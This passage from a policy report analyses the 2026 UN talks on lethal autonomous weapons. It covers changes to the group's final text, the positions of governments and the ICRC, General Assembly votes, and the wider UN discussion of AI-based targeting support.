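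Human Rights Watch reports that the text was also narrowed to refer only to international humanitarian law (IHL) rather than international law in general. This matters because human rights law can also apply in wartime and has its own limits on killing. The change may not affect every paragraph. When the chair presented the report a week later, he described control as necessary for compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include more than IHL.

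### What counts as an autonomous weapon in the final text

Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how he read paragraph 25, the new characterisation. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said the paragraph depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' intentions or its primary function. The group had considered definitions by purpose but had not adopted them. Such definitions could have let a manufacturer avoid the text by describing an attack drone as a surveillance drone with an extra feature.

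The paragraph also distinguishes between a class of targets and a "specific group of targets". If a crew sets a weapon to find tanks and the weapon selects which tanks to hit, it is still a LAWS. If the people planning the attack have chosen a particular formation of tanks, the weapon can fall outside the characterisation. Delegations disagreed about how far this exclusion should go. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation opposed a reference to the moment of engagement, arguing that a person who has chosen the specific target has already made the critical judgement.

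Lundgren and Wood consider the final characterisation far too broad. They point out that many military systems built to destroy equipment can also kill people, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. But Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports the opposite complaint from a rights group, that the definition appeared to have been watered down. Both complaints can be right, because a test based on the capacity to kill covers almost every munition, but the exclusion for chosen targets could exempt many of them in practice.

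### Did the United States and Russia remove a duty to verify targets?

In late September several outlets repeated a *Washington Post* report about the last day of the talks. Citing three unnamed people and documents it had seen, the *Post* reported that the American and Russian delegations, each with about ten lawyers, had spent about 15 hours changing the text in a closed session. The UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left the room, according to The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*. Neither government nor the UN commented.

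Much of the report fits other evidence. UNODA's schedule shows no formal session on the Friday morning. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States as states that insisted on weaker wording, and confirms that the references to predictability, reliability and ethical considerations disappeared. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters on disputes over "lethality" and the section on human judgement and control, and cited two diplomats who said that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its position.

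The *Post* reported that the two delegations had also removed a provision requiring a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. This claim drew the headlines, but it is harder to confirm. The December text contains no such duty. The closest provision concerns the chain of command, under which a human should assess the legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of how the system identifies, selects and engages targets. An officer could make that assessment before launch, for a whole class of targets, without looking at any one of them.

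Docherty's summary of the draft on 1 September includes a human assessment of compliance, operational limits, human control over changes to the mission, and a means of deactivation. It does not mention a duty to check each target either. Human Rights Watch's list of the final cuts does not include such a duty, although campaigners would have had good reason to publicise its removal.

A weapon that needed a person to confirm every target before it fired would not engage targets without human intervention, so it would hardly be a LAWS. A text on autonomous weapons could still require confirmation for certain targets or situations. Fakti's version refers to "certain" targets, but The Insider's version and the headlines leave out that limit.

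The *Post*'s sources may have been describing a change to the provision on human assessment. Alternatively, a clause on verification may have been added during the closed talks and removed before morning. The formal transcripts cannot rule this out, because they stop before the group reconvened. The available evidence indicates that the two governments weakened the passages on human control and safety, but it does not establish that they deleted a general duty to verify targets.

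The claim became broader as other outlets repeated it. RBC-Ukraine's *США и Россия добились, чтобы человек не проверял выбранные ИИ военные цели* named the *Post* as its source but wrongly said the talks were about weapons of mass destruction. In November, RBC-Ukraine mentioned the removal of the verification duty as fact, without citing the *Post*.

### Türkiye's statement

Shortly before the meeting went into closed session, Türkiye explained the terms on which it would join the consensus. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads the provision on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to navigate or protect itself within limits that a human has authorised beforehand.

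The delegate also said that Türkiye understands each "must" in the text as referring to obligations a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so it does not accept that the paragraph on legal reviews gives it a new duty. The statement cites six paragraphs containing "must" as examples. Paragraph 36, which contains the measures for human control, is not among them.

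The chair agreed to put the statement on the record. The statement does not alter the text for other governments, but it matters for later negotiations. If a future protocol repeats the phrase "control and human judgement", supporters may argue that governments accepted a duty of human control in 2026. Türkiye can answer that it agreed to a description of existing law and said so before the adoption.

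### A munition that searches for radars

Two invented cases show how far the texts settle practical questions. In the first, a crew launches a munition to search a 10-by-10-kilometre square for 30 minutes. It will dive at the source of the first signal that matches a list of enemy air-defence radars. Intelligence officers believe four such radars are in the square.

Under the December text, this munition is a LAWS because it selects the radar itself, although the crew has chosen the type of target. It is not inherently indiscriminate, provided it can reliably distinguish an air-defence radar from a civilian one. The mission also has every kind of limit on the list: one type of target, 30 minutes, 100 square kilometres and a single engagement.

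The text gives no maximum for any of them. If a search of 100 square kilometres lasting 30 minutes is acceptable, the text does not explain why 1,000 square kilometres or six hours would not be. Acceptability depends on whether the crew can anticipate and limit the effects, and for that the location of the search area matters more than its size. Suppose the explosion is deadly within 50 metres. In countryside with 50 inhabitants per square kilometre, an average of 0.4 people would be within that distance. In a town with 5,000 per square kilometre, there would be about 39. A truck-mounted radar moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres during the 30-minute search, so the crew might launch expecting a strike in the countryside and instead cause one in the town.

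The December text also does not clearly require that anyone be able to call the munition back. It says states should ensure that people can deactivate a LAWS in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition with no radio link that destroys itself after 30 minutes could satisfy this provision, even though no one could call it back if a school bus stopped beside the radar in the twentieth minute. IHL separately requires feasible precautions, and lawyers could argue that a radio link was feasible, but the text does not settle that question.

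The September text leads to a similar result for the mission as described, because the munition chooses its targets within the class "enemy air-defence radars". If the commander has instead identified four radars individually and orders an attack on those four, they could be a "specific group of targets", which would put the attack outside the characterisation. But the chair also insisted that capability is what matters, and the munition can still attack a fifth radar that switches on nearby. The same weapon could therefore be a LAWS under one order and perhaps not under another, and the two parts of paragraph 25 seem to lead to different conclusions about the fifth radar.

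### A drone that attacks human heat shapes

In the second case, a commander sends an armed drone over one square kilometre for 20 minutes. Its infrared camera recognises the heat shape of a human body but cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Its software attacks up to five people without further human approval.

If 40 soldiers and ten civilians are in the area and the drone hits five of them at random, it will hit one civilian on average, and the chance that it hits at least one is about 69 per cent. Under both texts, the attack clearly violates the rule of distinction, and neither the time limit nor the small area can make it lawful.

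The answer is less clear if the civilians have left and all 50 people are soldiers. The commander can argue that the drone can be used lawfully in such a place, so the ban on inherently indiscriminate LAWS does not apply. But IHL also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a wounded soldier has much the same heat shape as a healthy one. Neither text settles whether this makes the weapon unlawful everywhere or only where somebody is likely to surrender.

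Under one line in the December text, states should restrict LAWS to "military objects". This might rule out the drone altogether, because a soldier is not an object and a literal reading would end all attacks on people by autonomous weapons. The drafters probably did not mean to go that far, since the line comes under "should" and its stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians, not to protect soldiers. Docherty did not mention the restriction in her list of operational limits in September, and she said that the prohibitions ought to cover weapons that target people, so she apparently did not think they already did.

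If the commander chooses a particular platoon, the September text also does not specify how closely the people attacked must match the group the commander had in mind. The chair's example of a specific group was "a particular formation". A reconnaissance team might see 30 soldiers in a trench at 14:00, and two medics might join them before the drone arrives at 14:20. The drone would still select which people to strike. If the exclusion applies, the measures on human control do not apply to the attack, although IHL does.

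### Does "context-appropriate" empty the duty?

Under the context-based formula, the state that uses the weapon also decides what control the context requires. If one army insists on a radio link and another relies on self-destruction, both can call their control appropriate. Russia wants to leave the forms of control to states, which would make this discretion almost complete. Critics can argue that the duty therefore has little content, because a government could rarely be in breach of it.

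Supporters of a flexible standard can reply that no fixed rule would suit the range of weapons involved. Lundgren and Wood note that the usual broad definition includes anti-radar missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. Suppose a ship detects eight missiles 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The crew has 50 seconds, or about six seconds per missile. If the crew had to approve each target individually, the missiles could sink the ship, but a rule loose enough for the ship would allow far too much freedom to a drone hunting people in a town.

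The reply is a convincing argument against a single standard for every weapon, but some rules can apply everywhere. The December text already contains a few. No system should significantly change its own mission, and nobody may use a system whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Negotiators could add rules for particular weapons, such as a ban on attacking people or a requirement for a radio link over populated areas, without imposing the same procedure on a ship's defences.

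Other rules of IHL also depend on context. "Excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions have no numerical values, but military lawyers can apply these standards because they are legal obligations with decades of practice behind them. The formula for human control is not a legal obligation and has no such history of practice. The American proposal to list specific measures instead could help if the measures were precise and binding, but the United States also sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement, according to Reuters.

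In September the delegations removed provisions on reliability and traceability from the text, which weakens the case for flexibility in one respect. If the standard varies, there has to be a way to check afterwards how a state applied it. If the radar munition hit a clinic, investigators would need to know what the crew had been told about the area, which signal the munition had followed, and whether it had behaved as it did in tests. The two provisions would have helped them find out.

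## Which states want binding rules, which do not, and why?

Almost every government that spoke at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 praised the GGE's report, including several that had argued over its wording the week before. But they disagreed about how it should be used. Brazil's delegate called it "a firm foundation for future negotiations", while Türkiye had accepted it only as a "technical reference".

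Some governments want to negotiate a treaty now, others are open to one, others prefer guidance or more talks, and a few say existing law is enough. These groups overlap. The United States, for instance, relies on existing law but would accept a non-binding instrument that explains it. The statements made that week are a better guide to positions than press summaries, although the automatic United Nations transcript may get single words wrong.

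### Governments that want to negotiate now

Austria wanted the Review Conference to open negotiations on a protocol. Its delegate told the September meeting that another mandate for discussion "will not solve any outstanding issues". Austria's reasons were that the technology is advancing quickly and that states might otherwise settle into "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" of the law. Brazil also asked for a legally binding protocol. It rejected outright the option of continuing the GGE's existing mandate, one of the possible next steps in a paper that Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated.

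Mexico, New Zealand, Colombia, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines also asked for negotiations. Switzerland wants a legally binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding rules and political commitments.

In March 2026, Pakistan's delegate gave one reason for impatience. According to another United Nations transcript, he recalled that in 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had sat until one or two in the morning, asking delegations whether they could accept each passage, and "ended up deleting almost everything from the report".

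The African parties to the CCW joined these states as a group in the same month, with a statement supporting a legally binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the final GGE session, they called the draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". South Africa, speaking for itself a week later, argued that rising military spending and international tension were reasons to negotiate, and warned against moving the subject out of the CCW. Egypt had made the moral case in New York in 2023, when its representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

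### Governments open to a treaty

France and Germany both joined a statement in September 2025 whose signatories said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". A year later France said that the GGE's new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but added that views differed and that it would work towards a mandate everyone could accept. It also listed subjects that experts still had to discuss, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported that France was one of 50 countries that called it "urgent" on 22 October 2026 to establish human control over the use of force.

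Germany was more reserved in September 2026. Its delegate looked forward to "advancing and deepening our collective work on a meaningful instrument" and did not use the words "negotiate" or "binding". Italy's position was closer to France's, because it spoke of refining the definition of LAWS "in the negotiation of a future instrument". All three would probably join negotiations, but none made them a condition for continuing.

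In a very short statement, China's delegate said that China "supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and expected a "mutually acceptable mandate" from the Review Conference. Those words are compatible with a treaty, a code of conduct or several more years of talks. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told AFP that China carefully cultivates this ambiguity. According to Excélsior, she said that Beijing says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. This lets China sound favourable without accepting any limit, because it can decide for itself when conditions are ripe.

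Singapore described a legally binding instrument as the "gold standard" many governments hope for, but thought a premature one would not meet that standard. It was willing to consider a mandate for more detailed legal and technical work.

### Governments that prefer guidance or more talks

In September the United States still wanted the GGE to clarify existing law. It also suggested that governments voluntarily tell each other how they apply that law to LAWS, which it thought would build confidence whatever else the group achieved. In early October it proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted one year, according to *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel. Varella (2026) writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March the American delegation had refused to accept the central term, "human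 control", and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Shortly before the GGE adopted its report, the Turkish delegate repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye prefers a document that sets out where governments agree, and it did not want the text to limit legitimate research, development or industry.

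India shares the concern about industry and asked delegates to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". It also said that states "inhabit different security realities". India considers the GGE's elements a good foundation, but would use the group to compare how states apply them at home. It opposes parallel mandates and sets of rules, which probably explains some of its distrust of resolutions from New York.

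The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea did not say in September whether an instrument should be binding. The British delegate wanted a mandate that would "command broad support" and preserve the consensus on the report. Japan hoped for rules that could win consensus and asked for a balance between humanitarian and security considerations. South Korea stressed "the importance of bringing all major states into the process". None of the three joined the September 2025 statement. A government that puts consensus first will in practice support something weaker than a treaty as long as Russia or the United States objects to one, even if it does not object itself.

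Ukraine's position is less clear. It did not join the 2025 statement, but it also did not vote against the First Committee's resolution in October 2026, as five governments did. Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones against Ukraine, and Ukraine's defence industry is working on autonomous drone swarms, according to The Times of Israel. A treaty that Ukraine accepted and Russia rejected would be of doubtful benefit to Ukraine during the war.

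### Governments that rely on existing law

Russia's delegate said in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and claimed that lethal autonomous weapons systems have "big advantages" and could significantly reduce the negative effects of using force. Russia was willing to continue the Group of Governmental Experts as a forum for discussion. In March, it had said that it would not be a tragedy if the group made no recommendations.

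Israel has shown its position mainly through its votes. It abstained on the first LAWS resolution in 2023 and voted against the one in October 2026. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists it with the United States and Russia among the big arms producers that opposed regulation.

### The position of the Red Cross

The ICRC has no vote in the CCW, but its proposals are more specific than those of most governments. It wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) contains proposed wording and the reasons for it.

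The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft report then under discussion already had a paragraph prohibiting their use, and the ICRC asked governments to keep it, along with the requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Brazil later complained that the final report fell short on this prohibition.

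The second ban was missing from the draft. It would prohibit governments from developing or using LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine-ban treaty. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile, the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target, represents people in some other way.

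The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. They could hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The organisation also expects police and security forces to use them once they exist. Human rights law allows both to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which would probably rule out an autonomous attack. Armed groups and criminals could acquire the weapons too.

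All other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military objective. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained a similar restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored. It also wanted to keep the draft's measures on human control and its requirement for tests in realistic and varied conditions.

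Under these rules, the hypothetical radar munition could be lawful if it was predictable enough, because an air-defence radar is military by nature. The hypothetical heat-seeking drone would be illegal even if every person in the area were a healthy soldier. One drawback is that a force could not send an autonomous weapon after the borrowed bus, even when attacking it would be lawful. A person would have to select that target.

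Despite the gaps, the ICRC called the August draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations and asked governments to hold them in 2027.

### Votes in New York

The General Assembly's plenary votes on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) weeks after the First Committee does, but newspapers often report the committee's vote as the Assembly's decision. The two results can differ by a dozen votes because some delegations miss one of the meetings.

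| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Plenary: for, against, abstaining | Main request in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 (1 November) | 152, 4, 11 (22 December) | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 (5 November) | 166, 3, 15 (2 December) | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 (6 November) | 164, 6, 7 (1 December) | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
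| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 (29 October) | No vote reported by late November | Negotiation of rules |

The committee figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN's library records the plenary results for both years. SGI's *Adoption of UN resolution marks a historic milestone toward new international law* gives both 152 and 141 votes in favour for December 2023, but 152 matches Stop Killer Robots' count.

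Support has held steady at between 90 and 93 per cent of the states that voted or abstained in each of these votes, even though the request became more demanding. The 164 states that voted yes in 2023 were asking only for a report, so the 163 yes votes in 2026 are stronger evidence of demand for negotiations.

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that five states, including Belarus, India and Mali, voted against the draft in committee in 2023. Russia also announced a vote against, and separate votes against several paragraphs, according to the UN General Assembly record. In October 2026 there were again five opponents, but India and Mali were no longer among them. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

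The United States voted in favour in 2023, and Israel abstained. The number of opponents in the committee rose from three in 2024 to five in 2025, so both probably began voting against in 2025, after a new administration took office in Washington. The stronger text may also have contributed, since a government can welcome a report on autonomous weapons and still refuse to negotiate a treaty about them. China and Iran abstained in both 2023 and 2026.

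### From 42 states to 76

In Geneva, supporters of negotiations have used joint statements to show how many they are. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) represented 39 parties to the CCW and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. The signatories included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Pakistan. Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone were the only African states among the 42.

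According to Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, Brazil later submitted the statement to the November 2025 meeting as a working paper on behalf of 44 states, and by the end of the year 46 states had supported either the statement or the paper. The group reports that another 26 states backed negotiations on the basis of the rolling text in March 2026, many of them through the African Group's statement, bringing the total to 72. Varella also describes a rise from over 40 to over 70 within the week.

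The figure of "over 70" adds up support from separate statements. At the last GGE session, 47 countries supported an updated joint statement delivered by Brazil, and four of them had not taken this position before. That brought the total to 76 by 4 September 2026, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. These governments had endorsed versions of the text written before the final night's cuts, although Brazil and Cuba said afterwards that even the weakened report was a sufficient foundation.

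Other counts measure looser kinds of support. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument at some point, and Africanews puts the number backing regulation at around 100. Neither figure is comparable to the 76 states, some of which have endorsed negotiations without saying that the result should be binding.

The balance is also closer among the most active delegations. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March session, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often. Because the forum works by consensus, the eight countries that did not support an instrument have more influence than their number suggests.

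### Is existing law enough?

Nobody in the GGE disputes that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and Russia concludes from this that further prohibitions are unnecessary. Opponents of specific terms have also argued that human control does not appear in existing law, so governments should not write it into a new text as if it were already law.

Pakistan answered in March that governments should judge a safeguard by whether it addresses this century's problems, not by whether its wording already appears in the law. Belgium gave a more practical reason. Its delegate said military commanders want a clear framework because they will have to answer for what goes wrong, and arms manufacturers and software developers want guidance on their legal risks.

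If governments need years of work to establish how the existing rules apply, as the American position implies, those rules do not yet answer many of the questions a commander will face. That does not mean the answers must be binding. Governments can revise guidance more quickly than a treaty, and India has reason to want norms that keep pace with the technology.

In an example from the ICRC, a commander launches an autonomous weapon at a bus full of soldiers, and it strikes half an hour later, after civilians have boarded. If states adopted only guidance, lawyers could argue for a long time over whether the commander had taken feasible precautions. A rule limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature would settle the question, but it would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today. States mainly disagree about whether that trade-off is fair, and restating existing law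 cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Could autonomy reduce harm to civilians?

Russia's claim about the advantages of LAWS is plausible for some uses. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and a weapon that recognises one type of radar may hit fewer wrong targets than artillery fired at the same area. Supporters of the two-tier approach can accept this, because they would still permit many such weapons. The ICRC's proposals would allow the anti-radar weapon and a ship's defences against missiles.

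The claim is weakest for attacks on people. Varella recounts that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2026 that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". His remark concerned general-purpose models. A narrow targeting program may be easier to test, but surrender is still difficult to recognise with one, because a soldier may raise his hands, drop a rifle or lie still, and a wounded man may do none of these.

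A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths. If human crews make 100 attacks and hit the wrong target in 4 per cent of them, they hit 4 wrong targets. An autonomous weapon with an error rate of 2 per cent would hit 20 if it were so cheap that the army made 1,000 attacks. Excélsior reports that Stop Killer Robots says low production costs could allow these systems to multiply rapidly.

Neither Russia nor its opponents offered figures in September. To settle whether autonomy protects civilians, governments would need records of how the weapons performed in combat. Those that expect it to protect them therefore have a good reason to bring back the traceability requirement.

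### Who would be accountable?

If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the state that used it remains responsible under international law, and a commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack can face trial. Opponents of a treaty can point out that the GGE's report already affirms this responsibility. Cuba, which supports a treaty, made a similar point when it said that no algorithm can replace the legal and ethical obligations of states and individuals.

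Criminal responsibility is hard to establish when nobody intended harm. For example, an engineer might train the software on pictures of trucks, a tester might approve it in the desert, and a commander might then use it in a snowy town, where it mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew, so a court would struggle to convict any of them, although the victims' government could still claim compensation from the commander's state.

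Accidents with ordinary weapons can have the same result, but autonomy can widen this gap because more of the decision lies in software that the commander did not write. Belgium expects developers and manufacturers to be held liable too when they fail to take proper care. Mexico regretted in September that the report was not stronger on traceability and accountability. A treaty could help by setting out who must test the weapon, who must understand its limits, and what records the army must keep. These duties would not guarantee a conviction, but investigators would know whose job it was to prevent the mistake.

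### Could anyone verify a ban?

Two drones can look identical even if one's software asks an operator for permission to attack and the other's does not. Inspectors could not tell them apart without examining the code, and an engineer could change the setting after they left. Türkiye has said that the GGE's report should not require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. If other governments take the same position, inspectors could not check these weapons the way they count missiles or warheads.

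Supporters can reply that the CCW has never depended on inspections, and that the rule against attacking civilians has no inspectors. States still value such rules, partly because the rules shape training and purchases, and partly because violations leave evidence. Investigators could examine a drone's wreckage, intercept its communications or recover its records, and a state would struggle to explain away a munition that hunted people without a radio link.

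This kind of checking works only after an attack, and only if someone can reach the evidence. It would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival was secretly preparing thousands of autonomous drones. The objection is therefore stronger against a ban on development and possession than against rules on use. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would provide some information, but no government could check whether it was true.

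### Is a treaty worth having without the main producers?

Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of developing and using LAWS stayed outside it. South Korea, India and Japan made similar arguments for the CCW, in which the main military powers take part. The risk that such states would stay outside a binding instrument is serious, because the United States, Russia and Israel voted against negotiations in New York in October 2026, and China abstained.

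The Philippines objected to leaving the subject mainly to the great military powers, since autonomous weapons concern every country. New Zealand argued that a treaty would create common obligations and a durable framework. Such a treaty would include some major arms producers, because France, Germany, Italy and Sweden all have large arms industries and joined the call for negotiations. It could also affect companies in other countries that want to sell to its members. Earlier weapons treaties that major powers refused to join offer some evidence of how large this effect might be.

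Governments that fear binding rules would restrict them but not their rivals may also overestimate that disadvantage. If France accepted a protocol and then fought a country that had not, Article 7 of the CCW means that France would not normally have to follow the protocol's limits on use against that country. This makes joining safer for an army, but it leaves civilians with the least protection in a war against a state outside the protocol. A ban on producing certain weapons would still put members at a disadvantage against rivals that had refused to join, because France could not build a stockpile on the day such a war began.

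## What does the UN discuss about military AI beyond autonomous weapons?

The talks on LAWS cover only autonomous weapons, so they leave out most military uses of AI, such as sorting intercepted calls, predicting when a lorry will need new parts, planning supply routes and proposing targets to officers.

The General Assembly has discussed other military uses of AI since 2024 under the broader heading of "AI in the military domain". The Netherlands and South Korea proposed this second track, which has produced two resolutions, a report by the Secretary-General and a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), of the human rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, describe lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as a "narrow subset" of military AI. They write that the Assembly meant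 the second track to complement the talks on LAWS rather than replace them.

### Targets proposed by software

Decision-support systems caused the most concern in the new discussion. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June meeting, lists several. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems draw inferences from data to classify people or objects. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, British forces tested ASGARD, a prototype that its promoters said could cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes. In the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's language model Claude to help identify priority targets and choose munitions.

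A person approves the strikes in such a system but may have little control over them. Suppose two officers have a six-hour shift to review targets that a program has proposed. A proper check takes 20 minutes, in which an officer compares the picture with earlier footage, looks the building up on a list of protected sites, and estimates how many civilians are inside. Together, the officers can properly check 36 targets in the shift, but the program proposes 240. If they have to review them all, they have three minutes for each and will mostly look at a cropped image and a confidence score.

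Suppose also that one proposal in ten is wrong, that a full check catches three errors out of four, and that a three-minute check catches only one in four. If the officers fully check 36 targets, about one mistaken strike will get through. If they give all 240 a three-minute check, 18 will. The share of strikes that hit the wrong target rises from under 3 per cent to nearly 8 per cent, even though an officer has approved every strike.

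More time would solve only part of the problem, because automation bias would remain and, as Human Rights Watch points out, an error may not be visible on the screen. The officers see the image the program selected, but may not see the discarded footage of children walking into the building. Taylor Kate Woodcock's doctoral thesis found that long reliance on AI can subtly change how commanders make legal assessments, according to a summary by the Asser Institute (2026), an international law research centre in The Hague. A commander who weighs civilian harm against military advantage may be using the software's estimates for both.

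A commander may need to decide quickly about a rocket launcher that is about to fire, because it may be gone in five minutes. That urgency would not justify rushing decisions about the other 239 proposals. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot excuse poor precautions by citing time pressure it created by choosing a faster method of attack.

As with autonomous weapons, courts could find it hard to convict anyone. Marta Bo, another Asser Institute researcher, has studied responsibility for war crimes in connection with Project Maven, the Pentagon programme launched in 2017 to help analysts review drone footage. She identifies problems in proving intent and knowledge. If the software labels a school as a barracks, the officer who approved the strike can say he honestly believed the label. The Asser Institute says that reports of Maven's alleged use in attacks on Iran, including one that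 hit a school in Minab, have added to these concerns.

### Two resolutions and a report

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced their first draft resolution on military AI in October 2024. Its sponsors included the United States, Austria, Brazil, France, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). The General Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on them.

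The Secretary-General's report, A/80/78, is dated 5 June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, calls it the first by a Secretary-General on military AI. Like the 2024 report on LAWS, it summarises governments' replies "without prejudice to their individual positions" (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, 2025). About 30 countries contributed. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, later said the replies showed "universal agreement" that humanitarian law applies to military AI. Nearly every government worried that armed groups would acquire advanced systems, but governments disagreed about which forum should make rules.

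The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee in 2025 with a draft resolution proposing three days of informal exchanges. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* (2025), the Dutch delegate said that AI "can protect civilians and prevent wars" in the right hands but can have the opposite result in the wrong ones. The General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

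*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) dates the vote to 5 December 2025, but UNODA's page for the meeting gives 1 December. The 1 December date is correct, because the Assembly voted on the draft at the same meeting as that year's resolution on LAWS, which the UN's library dates to 1 December. 5 December may be when the UN distributed the text, since its documents also carry that date.

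In one year the United States went from sponsoring work on the subject to voting against it. Its delegation said the 2025 text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution imposes very little. It repeats that international law applies, sets up the meeting, and calls for help for countries with less access to AI. It also divides a system's life into eleven stages, from pre-design to decommissioning, several of which became topics for the meeting.

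### The informal exchanges of June 2026

The meeting, from 15 to 17 June, was open to all UN members, observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, universities, campaigners and companies. Many governments from all regions attended, but the United States did not. Joris and colleagues report that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces did not take an active part.

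UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda, divided the three days into thirteen sessions.

| Session | Subject | Some of what UNODA asked participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (15 June) | Opening statements | What are your national policies? |
| 2 | Terms and concepts | What is the "military domain"? How does AI safety differ from AI security? |
| 3 | Current trends | How could AI protect civilians? Could it cause an arms race? |
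| 4 | Design and testing | What can tests of military AI not show? |
| 5 (16 June) | Deployment and use | What supervision and means of override are necessary? |
| 6 | Purchase, operation and retirement | When should a force withdraw a system from service? |
| 7 | AI combined with other technologies | Can existing weapons bans cope with AI? |
| 8 | Cooperation and training | Which skills do states need first? |
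| 9 (17 June) | Governments' initiatives | What do these initiatives have in common? |
| 10 | Other initiatives | What has industry developed to support peace and security? |
| 11 | Proposed norms | How can governments avoid a patchwork of rules? |
| 12 | Next steps | Which forum and format would suit further talks? |
| 13 | Closing remarks | What are the main lessons? |

The published accounts of delegations' answers come mostly from researchers and campaigners, and they cover the final day in more detail than the first two.

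In general remarks on 15 June, Singh, speaking for India, said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that people must keep judgement and oversight throughout a system's life. He also asked for "equitable access" to AI for developing countries and objected to competing sets of rules.

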